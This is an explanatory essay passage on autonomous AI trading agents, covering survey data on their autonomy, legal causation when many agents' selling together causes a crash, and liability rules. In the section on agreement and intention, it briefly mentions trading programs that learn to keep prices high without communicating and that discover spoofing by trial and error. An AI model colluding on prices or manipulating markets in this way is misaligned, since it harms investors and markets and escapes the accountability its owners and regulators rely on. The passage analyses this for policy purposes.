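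The danger from autonomous trading agents is still mostly in the future. In a joint survey by the two British authorities, 80% of the financial firms that answered in full used agents to support human decisions, and 46% had agents that could act within set limits. Only 22% reported conditional autonomy, and 2% broad autonomy. Human traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. They have an obvious interest in that forecast, but the survey is consistent with it. Regulators therefore have some time to require firms to use varied rules before they settle on identical ones, which would be cheaper than changing the rules afterwards.

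### Who answers for harm that nobody intended

If a single agent makes an unauthorised payment, investigators can look for its owner and its instructions, though even this can be difficult. Business Quarter notes that firms will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it was allowed to do. Breeden leaves open how the rules should assign liability for an agent's mistaken or fraudulent payments.

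Group harm also makes legal causation hard to establish. Suppose ten firms' agents each push share prices down by 0.8%, and the total fall of 8% bankrupts a fund that can survive a fall of no more than 7%. If any one firm had not acted, prices would still have fallen by 7.2% and the fund would still have failed. The usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action, so each firm could argue that it did not cause the failure.

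Courts have sometimes found ways around such problems. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California let a woman seek damages from several drug manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because she couldn't show which of them had made the pills her mother took. Her case differs from the crash, since a single manufacturer had caused her injury, whereas all ten firms contributed to the crash. But each firm's share of the agents' total selling might still be a workable basis for dividing the cost.

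Laws that depend on agreement or intention can also be hard to apply to learning programs. Competition law in the United States and the European Union generally prohibits agreements and similar coordination between firms, so it is unclear how far it covers programs that learn to keep prices high without communicating. Spoofing depends on what the trader intended, so if a program discovers it by trial and error, a prosecutor has to say whose intention counts. Hammond and colleagues list responsibility and liability for harm that no single AI system caused among the problems that still need research.

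One way to close the gap is to hold a person responsible in advance. In 2024 Hall warned that heads of trading would answer for whatever their AI systems did, as Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports. This works well for harm that could have been found by testing the firm's own program. It seems less fair for a crash that depends on rivals' programs, which no outsider can inspect. More of the responsibility for such a crash should probably fall on whoever can see or change the group of programs, such as an exchange, a regulator or the provider of a widely shared model. A firm should also bear more responsibility if it had been warned about the danger of a shared selling rule, because it could have foreseen the result.

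Liability alone may not produce enough prevention. Nagaraj and Lee show that firms connected by contagion spend too little on prevention because much of the benefit goes to others, and that the shortfall grows with how far the harm can spread. An adviser's duty to a client can even add to the harm, since selling quickly in a crash may be right for the client but bad for the market. Kohli's varied rules partly avoid this conflict because every client still has a limit on risk.

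Some people who lose money have nobody to claim from. About 26% of British adults trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. These chatbots fall outside financial regulation, so the usual routes to compensation don't apply. If thousands of people sell on the same chatbot's advice, the law may treat each sale as a separate private decision.
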